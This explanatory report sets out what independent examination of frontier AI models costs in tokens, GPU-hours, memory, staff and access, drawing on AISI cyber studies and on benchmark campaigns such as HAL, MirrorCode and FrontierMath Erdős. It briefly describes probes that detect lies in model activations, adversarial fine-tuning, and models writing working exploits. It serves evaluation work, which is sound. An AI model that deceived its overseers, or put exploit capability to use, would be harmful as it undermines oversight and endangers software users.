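# What it takes to examine a frontier AI model independently: compute, engineering and public budgets

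## The resources an outside examination needs

A small number of companies build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and test them before release. In an outside examination, people the developer does not employ do similar work. They come from government institutes, university groups, nonprofit laboratories and commercial auditing firms, and they want to know what a model can do, how it behaves when someone tries to misuse it, and whether the developer's published account of it is right.

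A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. The model consists of weights, the learned numbers used to predict the next token from the text before it. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, alter it and look inside it. The resources an outside examination needs depend largely on who has that copy.

Outsiders examine models in four main ways. In an inference sweep, they run the finished model on a large set of tasks, usually several times each, and count the successes. Each attempt at a task is called a run. A harness, the software around the model, gives it tools such as a command line and passes back the results. The model continues until it finishes or reaches its token budget, the limit on tokens for that run. Sweeps also require elicitation, the work of getting the model to perform as well as it can, because a poorly designed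 harness makes a capable model score badly.

In adversarial fine-tuning, the examiner trains the model further, for example on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, to find out what a hostile user could turn it into. Researchers who study a model's internals instead record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, and search them for patterns, such as those that accompany lying. Other examiners start from a claim the developer has published, such as a test score, and try to reproduce it or inspect the records behind it. This can take almost no computing, but it can still fail if nobody will hand over the records.

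An outside examination needs five resources: tokens, GPU-hours (an hour's use of one AI chip), chip memory, skilled staff time and access to the model. Tokens, GPU-hours and memory have market prices. Skilled staff also cost money, but few people can do the work. The developer of a closed model decides whether to grant access.

### Access, and who holds the weights

An examiner with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations. Grey-box access lies in between and typically includes the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words.

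Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how much the extra access helps in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* For one of their three tasks, they trained small detector networks to distinguish lies from honest replies by four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). They varied how deep into the model each detector's access went and how many transcripts it learned from. They scored the detectors from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for perfect separation. Detectors without access to hidden layers averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts. Those with access to one hidden layer averaged 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Nearly all the benefit of this access came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

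Access and data can therefore partly stand in for each other, at least in this task. The other two tasks, which used small purpose-built classifiers, gave opposite results. In estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, extra queries helped considerably and extra access hardly at all, as one would expect for an average of outputs. But when a dishonest developer returned the model's answer to a different input, detectors given only the answer stayed at 0.5 however much data they had. An examiner who suspects this kind of substitution needs some access to the model's internals.

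I would not lean on the exact figures: → 

the four language models have 24 to 72 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open-weight models. What Goyal and colleagues call compute is the size of the detector, at most 30,000 parameters in the lie-detection task, so their finding that compute adds little has no bearing on the GPU-hours needed to run or train a large model. White-box access also did less than one might hope on unfamiliar material. With full access and all the data, the detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds.

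Developers of closed models keep the weights and sell access through an API, an interface that accepts prompts and returns text. Some used to sell fine-tuning the same way. In November 2026, OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, showed fine-tuning as closed to new users. The only models it still listed for fine-tuning were two versions of GPT-4.1 from April 2025, both marked as deprecated. An outsider therefore needs a special arrangement with OpenAI to fine-tune a current flagship model or read its activations.

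For this reason, most outside work that needs weights uses open-weight models as stand-ins, which are somewhat behind the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index of general capability, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the lag in cyber capabilities at 6–7 months as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai as the best open-weight model.

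Government testers get similar results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an earlier model in the same series, and in July 2026 put its lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in earlier internal tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro across several fields in April and placed it about 8 months behind the frontier. Open models may be further behind than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public with private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it allows that poor service from the companies hosting open models may inflate the gap on private benchmarks.

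Four to eight months seems a fair working range, with the longer end safer for cyber work. A dangerous ability found in a stand-in probably exists in the best closed models too, but its absence is much weaker evidence that they lack it. Stand-ins can also be worth examining for their own sake. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet shipped to users into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each.

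### Tokens

The cost of a sweep is a multiplication:

cost = tasks × repeats × tokens per run × price per token

A sweep of 100 tasks, each run 10 times with 20,000 tokens per run, would use 20 million tokens. At $40 per million, with every token charged at the output price, it would cost $800. Running the sweep on three models in four settings each would cost $9,600 in total. Real sweeps, such as those of the UK AI Security Institute, allow far more tokens per run.

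The price per token is the awkward term, because developers charge different rates for text the model reads, text it writes and text it has already read once. These were the standard rates of three leading models in the autumn of 2026, in dollars per million tokens, from OpenAI's list and from Anthropic's *Pricing*:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Developer's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
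| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | OpenAI, November |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | OpenAI, November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | Anthropic, October |

Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 costs the same $8 and $40 as GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Infostart's Hungarian news report *Még egy nagyot gurított az Anthropic a tőzsdei megmérettetése előtt* (2026). Anthropic halves its input and output prices for requests sent in batches, so examiners who can wait for their answers pay less. Batching suits question-and-answer tests better than long runs with tools, where each step has to wait for the one before.

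The cached column matters most in those long runs. A model retains nothing between calls, so at every step the harness resends the whole transcript with the latest tool result at the end. It may send the same early text a hundred times. With prompt caching, the developer stores the results of processing that text and charges a small fraction of the input price to read them back.

Suppose a run has 100 steps. It opens with a prompt of 2,000 tokens, and each step adds 500 tokens that the model writes and 1,500 that a tool returns, so the prompt is 200,000 tokens long by the last step. In total the model takes in 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 10.1 million tokens, of which only 200,000 are new. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rates without caching, the input costs $80.80 and the 50,000 tokens of output cost $2.00, for a total of $82.80. With caching, the 9.9 million repeated tokens cost $3.96, the new ones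 cost $2.00 at the $10 per million that OpenAI charges to store text for 30 minutes, and the output still costs $2.00. The total is $7.96, less than a tenth of the uncached price. This calculation assumes that every repeated token comes from the cache.

Caching saves much less on short runs. In Anthropic's worked example, an hour of coding with 50,000 input tokens falls from $0.705 to $0.525 when 40,000 of them come from the cache. The price change of October 2026, when Anthropic halved the cache-read price of its mid-range Claude Sonnet 5.5, is a better guide to ordinary long work. *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) estimated that the cut would make most agentic work, meaning work in many steps with tools, around 20% cheaper. That estimate implies that cache reads had made up about 40% of the bill.

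The caching discount is easy to lose. Anthropic's caches last five minutes or an hour, depending on the price paid, so if a tool runs for longer than that, the examiner has to pay for the whole transcript again. Rewriting the early part of the transcript has the same effect. Very long prompts can also cost more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists double input and cache rates for that model once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens. Caching also makes token budgets hard to compare. The run above used 10.15 million tokens counting every re-reading and about 200,000 without them, so anyone who multiplies a published token budget by a list price needs to know which count it uses.

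In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the price of running models on standard benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the tokens used by their prices. The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but the price of running the newest frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because those models were larger and reasoned at greater length. An examiner who always wants to test the best current model therefore faces rising prices.

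### Computation and GPU-hours

Examiners who hold the weights can rent chips instead of buying tokens. Two rules of thumb give the number of arithmetic operations they need:

running a model ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

training a model ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Parameters are a model's individual weights, and the active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token. In many large models, these are only part of the total. Each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so running the model takes 2 operations per active parameter per token. Training also works backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward run, which brings the total to about 6. Epoch AI uses the same factor of six in its estimates of training computation.

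Running a model with 40 billion active parameters on one billion tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, and training it on them takes about 2.4 × 10²⁰ (arithmetic). The training would take about 167 GPU-hours on chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 (arithmetic). Generating text one token at a time usually uses chips less efficiently, so the same conversion would underestimate the GPU-hours needed for a sweep.

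The price of a GPU-hour depends on how it is measured. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those rates, the 167 GPU-hours cost between about $460 and $590. Newer chips cost more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied rental prices of $9.52 for Nvidia's B200 and $10.85 for its B300 at the end of November.

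Rents have also risen during the year, although they usually fall as hardware ages. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published figures from Ornn Data, but news reports of them differ. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives increases since January of 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200, while the Russian report *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54% and 143%. By either set of figures, a grant requested on the basis of January's rents would now be too small.

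### Memory

An examiner with half the chips can still finish a job in about twice the time. A shortage of memory is harder to work around, because the whole model normally has to fit on the chips at once.

memory = total parameters × bytes per parameter

Memory must hold all of a model's weights, including those not used for a given token. A small model of 10 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 20 GB and fits on a single chip. A model of one trillion parameters at one byte each needs about 1,000 GB, which is too much for a standard server with eight 80 GB chips, such as H100s, and 640 GB in total. Two such servers have 1,280 GB, which leaves some room for the text being processed, and their 16 chips together rent for about $44 to $56 an hour at the October rates. Storing each weight in half a byte would reduce the model to 500 GB, so it would fit on one server, but the examiner would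 then be testing a slightly different model from the one people use.

Full training, in which every weight can change, needs much more memory. A common method takes about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for the gradient (the direction in which the weight should move), four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages that steady the training. A trillion parameters therefore need about 16,000 GB, which would fill 200 chips of 80 GB each and leave no memory for anything else (arithmetic). At the October rates, 200 H100s cost about $550 to $710 an hour (arithmetic).

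If the model with 40 billion active parameters in the earlier example has a trillion in total, its 167 GPU-hours of training would occupy 200 chips for only about 50 minutes (calculated without the time chips spend exchanging data). The bill is small, but the examiner has to find 25 linked servers and someone who can make them work together. Some methods need less memory because they freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones. This removes most of the 16 bytes per parameter, but the trillion frozen parameters still have to fit in memory.

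## The UK AI Security Institute's tests with large token budgets

A low token budget makes a sweep cheaper but can make a model look weaker than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute published three studies of this effect, in March, June and July 2026.

For the March study, the institute worked with Irregular, a firm that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. Each ran part of its private collection of cyber tasks on models released up to November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the institute allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps. A model can't take in a transcript that long at once, so the harness has to compress the older part as the run goes on, which is called compaction.

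Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, and newer models gained more than older ones. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a 20-fold increase, or a little over four doublings, so an examiner may pay up to 20 times as much per run for about four equal gains in success rate.

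Single runs were still cheap, costing the institute about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular's runs cost an average of under $1 on easier tasks, up to $20 on medium and most hard tasks, and close to $100 on a few of the hardest. The institute cautioned that it had enough runs to show the effect but too few to estimate success rates precisely.

### Why long tasks run out of tokens first

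For the July study, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the institute found the fewest tokens with which any model had solved each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. The software tasks came from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The institute then compared those minimums with the time a skilled person would need. The two followed a power law:

tokens needed ≈ a × (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

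Here a is a constant. If b is 1, a task ten times as long needs ten times the tokens. If b is 0.7, it needs about five times as many. The pattern holds even for the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, so wasteful runs probably do not explain it.

A token budget therefore limits the length of task a model can complete. Suppose an hour-long task needs 2 million tokens and b is 1. A budget of 2.5 million tokens covers tasks of up to 75 minutes, and a budget of 50 million covers tasks of up to 25 hours. The model can make a full attempt at tasks within the limit but fails longer ones, however capable it is. The Last Ones, one of the institute's longer tests, simulates an attack on a company network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

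The institute also estimated each model's 80% time horizon, the length of task, in expert time, at which the model succeeds four times out of five. When the budget rose 20-fold, from 2.5 to 50 million tokens, the estimate at the current frontier rose sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14. One recent model's horizon rose sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. If budgets were the only obstacle, the power law would predict a gain of at least 20-fold (our calculation), so models must also be failing long tasks for other reasons.

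The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Using the smaller budget, the institute had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would double them every 2.9 months (4.7 ÷ 1.6). This figure is only an illustration, because the earlier estimate covers a longer period.

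The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, the longest task in the suite would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Few people had been timed on those six. A 14-hour horizon is therefore longer than any task in the suite at the time, and it depends on the shape of the fitted curve. In May, the institute deliberately kept its trend at 2.5 million tokens because, with no cap, the best models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon.

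The May results also complicate the power law. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the long tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. Yet AISI's rule of thumb is that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a minute-long task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. These round numbers, best read as orders of magnitude, also rise faster than an exponent of 1 would allow, since an hour is only 60 times as long as a minute. *Think Fast* (2026), which looked at reasoning tokens alone, found a steeper relation than AISI did, with about 15 times the tokens for a tenfold rise in task length. An examiner can be fairly confident that longer tasks need larger token budgets, but not that any formula will give the right budget for a new model.

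### Where extra tokens help

Hacking suits large token budgets because an agent can see whether its exploit worked and try again. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger budgets also help in other fields. They ran six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They also reanalysed the institute's earlier data from 71 cyber tasks, capped at 50 million tokens, and from The Last Ones, capped at 100 million.

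In the main experiment, each model attempted each task ten times. In five of those runs, the harness replied to every answer with a neutral acknowledgement. In the other five, it reported whether each answer was correct (or, on the medical benchmark, gave a partial score) and ended the run at the first fully correct answer. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the harness ended the run if another model judged that three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

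| Benchmark | Tasks | Token budget per run | Gain over usual budgets | Runs that used the whole budget, without / with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 10 million | 1.3 points | 34.5% / 13.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 30 million | 0.3 points | 7.9% / 0.3% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 10 million | 11.7 points | 5.8% / 5.0% |
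| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 1.9% / 4.2% |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.0% / 0.5% |

The gains on mathematics and expert questions varied widely between models, and the mathematics result rests on only 12 tasks. For the two software benchmarks, the July study reports a much larger gain than McFadyen and colleagues found, about 25% when the budget rises from 1 to 10 million tokens. The figures differ because McFadyen and colleagues measured gains from the upper limits used in published tests, equivalent to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the improvement has already happened by those limits.

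On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. This may be because the benchmark depends more on what a model knows than on how long it works, but the automated grader or the simple harness could also be responsible. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, and on the cyber tasks, all ten models with data were still improving at 50 million. A score measured while performance is still improving is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

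Feedback also raised scores on two benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly added 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it was not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. Feedback made no significant difference to eventual success on the other three benchmarks. Whether it is fair to give feedback depends on the threat being studied. A hacker finds out at once if an exploit works, while someone asking an obscure scientific question usually has no one to check the answer. The cyber tasks all used feedback, so their scores measure performance when the model is told whether it has succeeded.

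An examiner can also divide the same tokens among several shorter runs and count the task as solved if any run succeeds. Splitting the budget ten ways raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 0.42 to 0.61, but on FrontierMath only from 0.63 to 0.65. The newest models gained least from splitting, and some did worse. Liu, Mang and colleagues found in *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) that agents working on open-ended problems with continuous scores eventually made less progress per token than fresh attempts would have. On one puzzle, three parallel sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat both a single long session and ten short ones. Giving one run a larger budget is therefore not always the best use of the money.

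Few published results contain enough detail to show whether the budget limited a model's performance. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for these benchmarks, 42 gave no token budget and 57 gave no cost cap.

### What the tests cost

The cyber suite is the easier bill to work out. With 71 tasks, five runs per task and the March average of $10 per run:

71 × 5 × $10 = $3,550 per model (arithmetic)

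If every run cost the March maximum of $60, the total would be $21,300 (arithmetic). The suite has since grown to 96 tasks, and running it at $10 per run would cost $4,800 (arithmetic). The $10 average comes from part of the suite and from models that are now about a year old, so testing a current model could cost more or less. These totals exclude staff, servers and the work of writing the tasks.

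The Last Ones costs much more per run. It has 32 steps across four subnets and about 20 machines, and the institute allows 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. At the developers' own prices, the same run would cost an estimated $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten runs of Opus 4.6 therefore cost about $850.

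Before the institute published these prices, the writer Drew Breunig had estimated that one attempt by Mythos Preview cost $12,500. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (2026), a blog post that repeated the figure and later corrected it, explains that Breunig had priced all 100 million tokens at the output rate of $125 per million. Most tokens in a long run are cached input, which costs far less. The $85 for Opus works out at $0.85 per million tokens, about a sixth of its list price for fresh input (arithmetic). Mythos Preview's list prices were five times those of Opus, which suggests about $425 per attempt if the mix of new and repeated text was the same (arithmetic). The institute has not published a price for a run that completed the attack.

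Ten runs give only a rough success rate. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The 95% confidence intervals are about 26% to 88% and 7% to 65% (our calculation), so the results do not establish which model is better at it. Narrowing the margin of error to 10 percentage points either way for one model would take about 96 runs, or some $8,200 at the Opus price (our calculation). The institute has saved money on some older models by making fewer long attempts. For Opus 4.5, it had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million.

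The main June experiment was far larger. If every run had used its whole budget, the five benchmarks would have taken 5.48 billion tokens for one run of every task:

(86 × 10) + (100 × 30) + (12 × 10) + (100 × 10) + (100 × 5) = 5,480 million tokens

With ten runs per task, the maximum is 54.8 billion tokens per model, or about 329 billion for all six (arithmetic). SWE-Bench Pro accounts for more than half of that maximum, although the extra tokens hardly improved results there.

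Actual use was lower because most runs ended early. With feedback, between half and two-thirds of runs on four of the benchmarks stopped at a correct answer. Most of the others stopped when the model began repeating itself. About 7% of all runs used their whole budget (calculated from the table). Those runs alone used about 3.5 billion tokens per model, so average use per model must be between about 3.5 and 54.8 billion (also calculated).

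At $0.85 per million tokens, that range comes to about $3,000 to $47,000 per model (arithmetic). The price is taken from long cyber runs in which Opus reread a lot of text, and those reread tokens were billed at a discount. The medical and expert questions involve no tools and probably a larger share of newly written text, so their tokens would cost more. Even so, a university group could pay for a smaller version of this experiment, particularly if it dropped the large token budgets on benchmarks where they made no difference.

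### Cost per success

An attacker who can try repeatedly may care less about the success rate than about the price of one success. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a measure for this:

cost per success = total cost of all runs ÷ number of successful runs

On one Irregular task, which involved a misused encryption scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On another, which required moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at an average of $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Successful runs on that task cost only $7.15 on average because the model stops when it reaches the goal. Failed runs continue to the limit and account for most of the cost.

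For this reason, the cost per success first falls and then rises as the budget grows. Take 100 runs at an invented price of $1 per million tokens:

- With a budget of 1 million tokens, one run succeeds. The total is about $100, or $100 per success.
- With 5 million, 20 runs succeed after an average of 3 million tokens each, and the other 80 use their whole budget. The total is $460, or $23 per success.
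- With 50 million, 10 more runs succeed after an average of 20 million tokens, and the remaining 70 use all 50 million. The total is $3,760, or about $125 per success (all arithmetic).

At first, a larger token budget allows runs that were close to a solution to finish. Later, the extra tokens mostly go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or is following a useless lead. AISI and Irregular both found in their data on difficult tasks that the cost falls and then rises as the budget grows. AISI suggests that examiners look for the budget at which the cost is lowest, to avoid overspending.

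That budget suits estimating what an attack would cost, but not finding the most a model can do. In the example, an examiner who stopped at 5 million tokens would miss a third of the successes. If no shorter run had solved the tasks in which those successes occurred, the model would appear unable to do them.

Rare successes are also expensive to detect. At a success rate of 1.7%, five runs have an 8% chance of including a success. A 95% chance takes about 175 runs, which would cost some $670 for that task at $3.81 each (arithmetic). A suite with five runs per task can therefore easily record no successes on a task that Irregular would regard as practically solved. Irregular recommends that examiners report how much they spent before giving up on a task, since a failure after $10,000 is stronger evidence that the model can't do the task than a failure after $2.

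The measure matters less when a failed attack would alert the target, because the attacker may then get only one chance. It also changes with prices, so a dollar figure soon becomes dated unless the token count accompanies it.

### Cost relative to human labour

If agents need more tokens for longer tasks, their growing abilities might only reflect greater spending. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that the well-known charts of task length leave out the cost of the work. According to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he concluded that this cost may be growing even faster than task length. By contrast, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, came to the view that the cost of AI work relative to the human labour it replaces has not risen with task length.

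The institute's power law fits Redwood's finding better. With an exponent of 1, the tokens needed per hour of human work stay constant as tasks get longer. With an exponent of 0.7, they halve when a task becomes ten times as long (our calculation). *Think Fast* reports a steeper relation, in which tokens per hour of human work rise by about 50% for each tenfold increase in length (our calculation). These token counts don't reflect changes in the price per token, which can separately raise or lower the cost of using a newer model.

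Redwood's finding is relevant to whether AI agents remain cheaper than people on long tasks, and therefore to whether longer time horizons merely reflect heavy spending, but it does not show that examinations will stay affordable. If The Last Ones costs $425 per attempt and a model completes it 6 times in 10, each success costs about $710, or $35 for each of the 20 hours an expert would need (arithmetic). At the same rate, a task that takes an expert 160 hours would cost about $5,700 per success (arithmetic). The cost relative to human labour would be the same, but the examiner would pay eight times as much for each success and would still need many runs to measure how often the model succeeds.

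## The cost of full benchmark campaigns by universities and nonprofits

Many research groups can afford to test one model on one benchmark. A campaign that covers several models, or a few very long tasks, costs much more. Published examples from universities and nonprofits range from about $40,000 to more than $220,000, and most of these figures exclude the researchers' time.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

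The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), hosted at Princeton University, compares models on agentic work. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total. Dividing the totals by the number of runs gives an average of less than $2 and about 115,000 tokens per run. AISI allows more than 400 times as many tokens per run in its cyber tests.

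Costs vary very widely around that average. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on the company's site for sharing models and data, lists the prices of the cheapest and most expensive evaluations on the leaderboard as of April 2026. Each price covers one run of the whole benchmark with one model and one harness.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cheapest | Dearest |
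|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | Analyses scientific data | $0.19 | $77 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces the results of research papers | $2 | $510 |
| SciCode | Programs scientific algorithms | $0.12 | $625 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes faults in real software | $4 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | Carries out tasks on live websites | $5 | $1,610 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web research | $7.80 | $2,829 |

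Token prices explain much of the spread. At the time of the study, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. Kapoor and colleagues left Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected that evaluation to cost about $20,000, half as much as the entire campaign.

More expensive runs were often no more accurate. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with the BrowserUse harness scored 40% for $1,577, while GPT-5 with the SeeAct harness scored 42% for $171. On GAIA, according to Hugging Face, OpenAI's o3 with a general-purpose harness scored 28.5% for $2,828, while a different agent scored 57.6% for $1,686. The most expensive model offered the best accuracy for its price on only one of the nine benchmarks.

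More reasoning did not reliably help either, as the higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons with a lower one. These results are weak evidence about the large token budgets that AISI studied, because the higher setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

The $40,000 also excludes a lot of engineering work. Before the team built shared software, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week, and running its tasks one after another could take weeks. The software spreads the tasks over hundreds of rented machines and finishes in hours. The team still had to repair harnesses when OpenAI removed a setting from its API, and it found that some hosting services could supply a compressed version of a model under the original's name. OpenAI gave the team credits for testing its models, so the team may not have had to raise the full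 $40,000 itself.

Kapoor and colleagues had to discard a set of evaluations that had already cost a significant amount, because a harness supplied with TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, included real test questions among its worked examples. They discovered this only when they searched the logs afterwards.

Most of these evaluations ran each task once. Hugging Face calculates that repeating everything eight times would raise the bill to about $320,000. Its article also cites a TAU-bench result in which performance fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, the agent would pass 1.7% of them eight times in a row (0.6⁸), so it must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, a difference that a single run can't show. HAL has since paused its evaluations of new models to work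 on reliability.

### MirrorCode

Many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch and METR launched MirrorCode in June 2026 to test models on much longer tasks. In each task, the model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It can run the original program and read the documentation. It succeeds only if its version produces the same output as the original on every test, including hidden ones.

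For the public leaderboard, Epoch AI uses 15 of the 25 programs, leaving out the small ones. Each model rebuilds each program in two programming languages and makes three attempts at each version:

15 programs × 2 languages × 3 attempts = 90 runs per model

A run can last seven days and use 10 billion tokens, which is 200 times the budget in AISI's cyber tests.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* gives the cost of two individual runs but no total per model. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions of gotree failed one test out of 2,001, which Epoch treats as near-perfect. The other run, on one of the largest programs, took 19 days and cost $2,600. It can't have been a leaderboard run, because those are limited to seven days.

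Two illustrations give a sense of the likely scale:

- 90 runs at the gotree price would cost $22,590.
- 90 runs at the price of the 19-day run would cost $234,000.

Neither figure is Epoch's actual bill, and the second is not an upper limit. The gotree run cost about $18 an hour, so 90 runs at that rate for the full seven days would cost about $271,000. The 19-day run cost less than $6 an hour, and at that rate the same 90 runs would cost about $86,000 (these dollar figures are calculated). Anyone planning a similar campaign would have to run a few pilot tasks before requesting funding.

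The cost of testing an earlier model is a poor predictor of the cost of testing a newer one. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* reported that GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1. At launch, Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%, and no model had completed any of the largest programs. Memorisation may explain part of that score, because the target programs are open-source and their code was probably in the training data. However, models also rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation, so Epoch doubts that it was the main factor in the results.

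### FrontierMath Erdős

For its next campaign, Epoch released FrontierMath Erdős in September 2026. It contains 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved when Epoch assembled the set. A model gets one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, so a full evaluation should cost at most $20,400 (68 × $300). Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models tested solved none.

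Epoch's evaluation of Astra exceeded its limit of $300 per attempt because Epoch tested a version that OpenAI had not yet released or priced. Its software counted spending at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra turned out to cost about twice as much. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that attempts recorded as reaching the limit had actually cost $545 to $572. They corrected the score by rejecting a third solution, which had cost $405. Epoch puts the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, which matches the intended budget. Scaling that figure by the overrun on individual attempts implies actual spending of about $36,000 to $38,000. Outside examiners who test models before release face the same risk whenever a developer has not announced its prices.

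Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different harness settings. These brought the number of solved problems to five and the cost of all attempts to more than $220,000.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

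The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600, or 2% of the total (arithmetic). Nearly all the rest was spent on failed attempts, including 172 attempts at 56 problems that Astra never solved. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate a cost of about $10,000 per solution under the $300 limit, but the whole effort cost at least $44,000 per solved problem (arithmetic). Three of the five solved problems had no solution costing less than $300, so the extra spending did reveal more, but the attempts varied too much to show how success depends on budget.

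Grading was almost free because models write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. First Proof, a similar project that accepts ordinary written proofs, needed thirty expert referees for 39 submissions. But Lean makes the task harder. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, the written proof took up 18 pages and the later Lean version took up 1.2 million lines. A model could therefore find a correct argument but use up its budget before finishing the Lean version.

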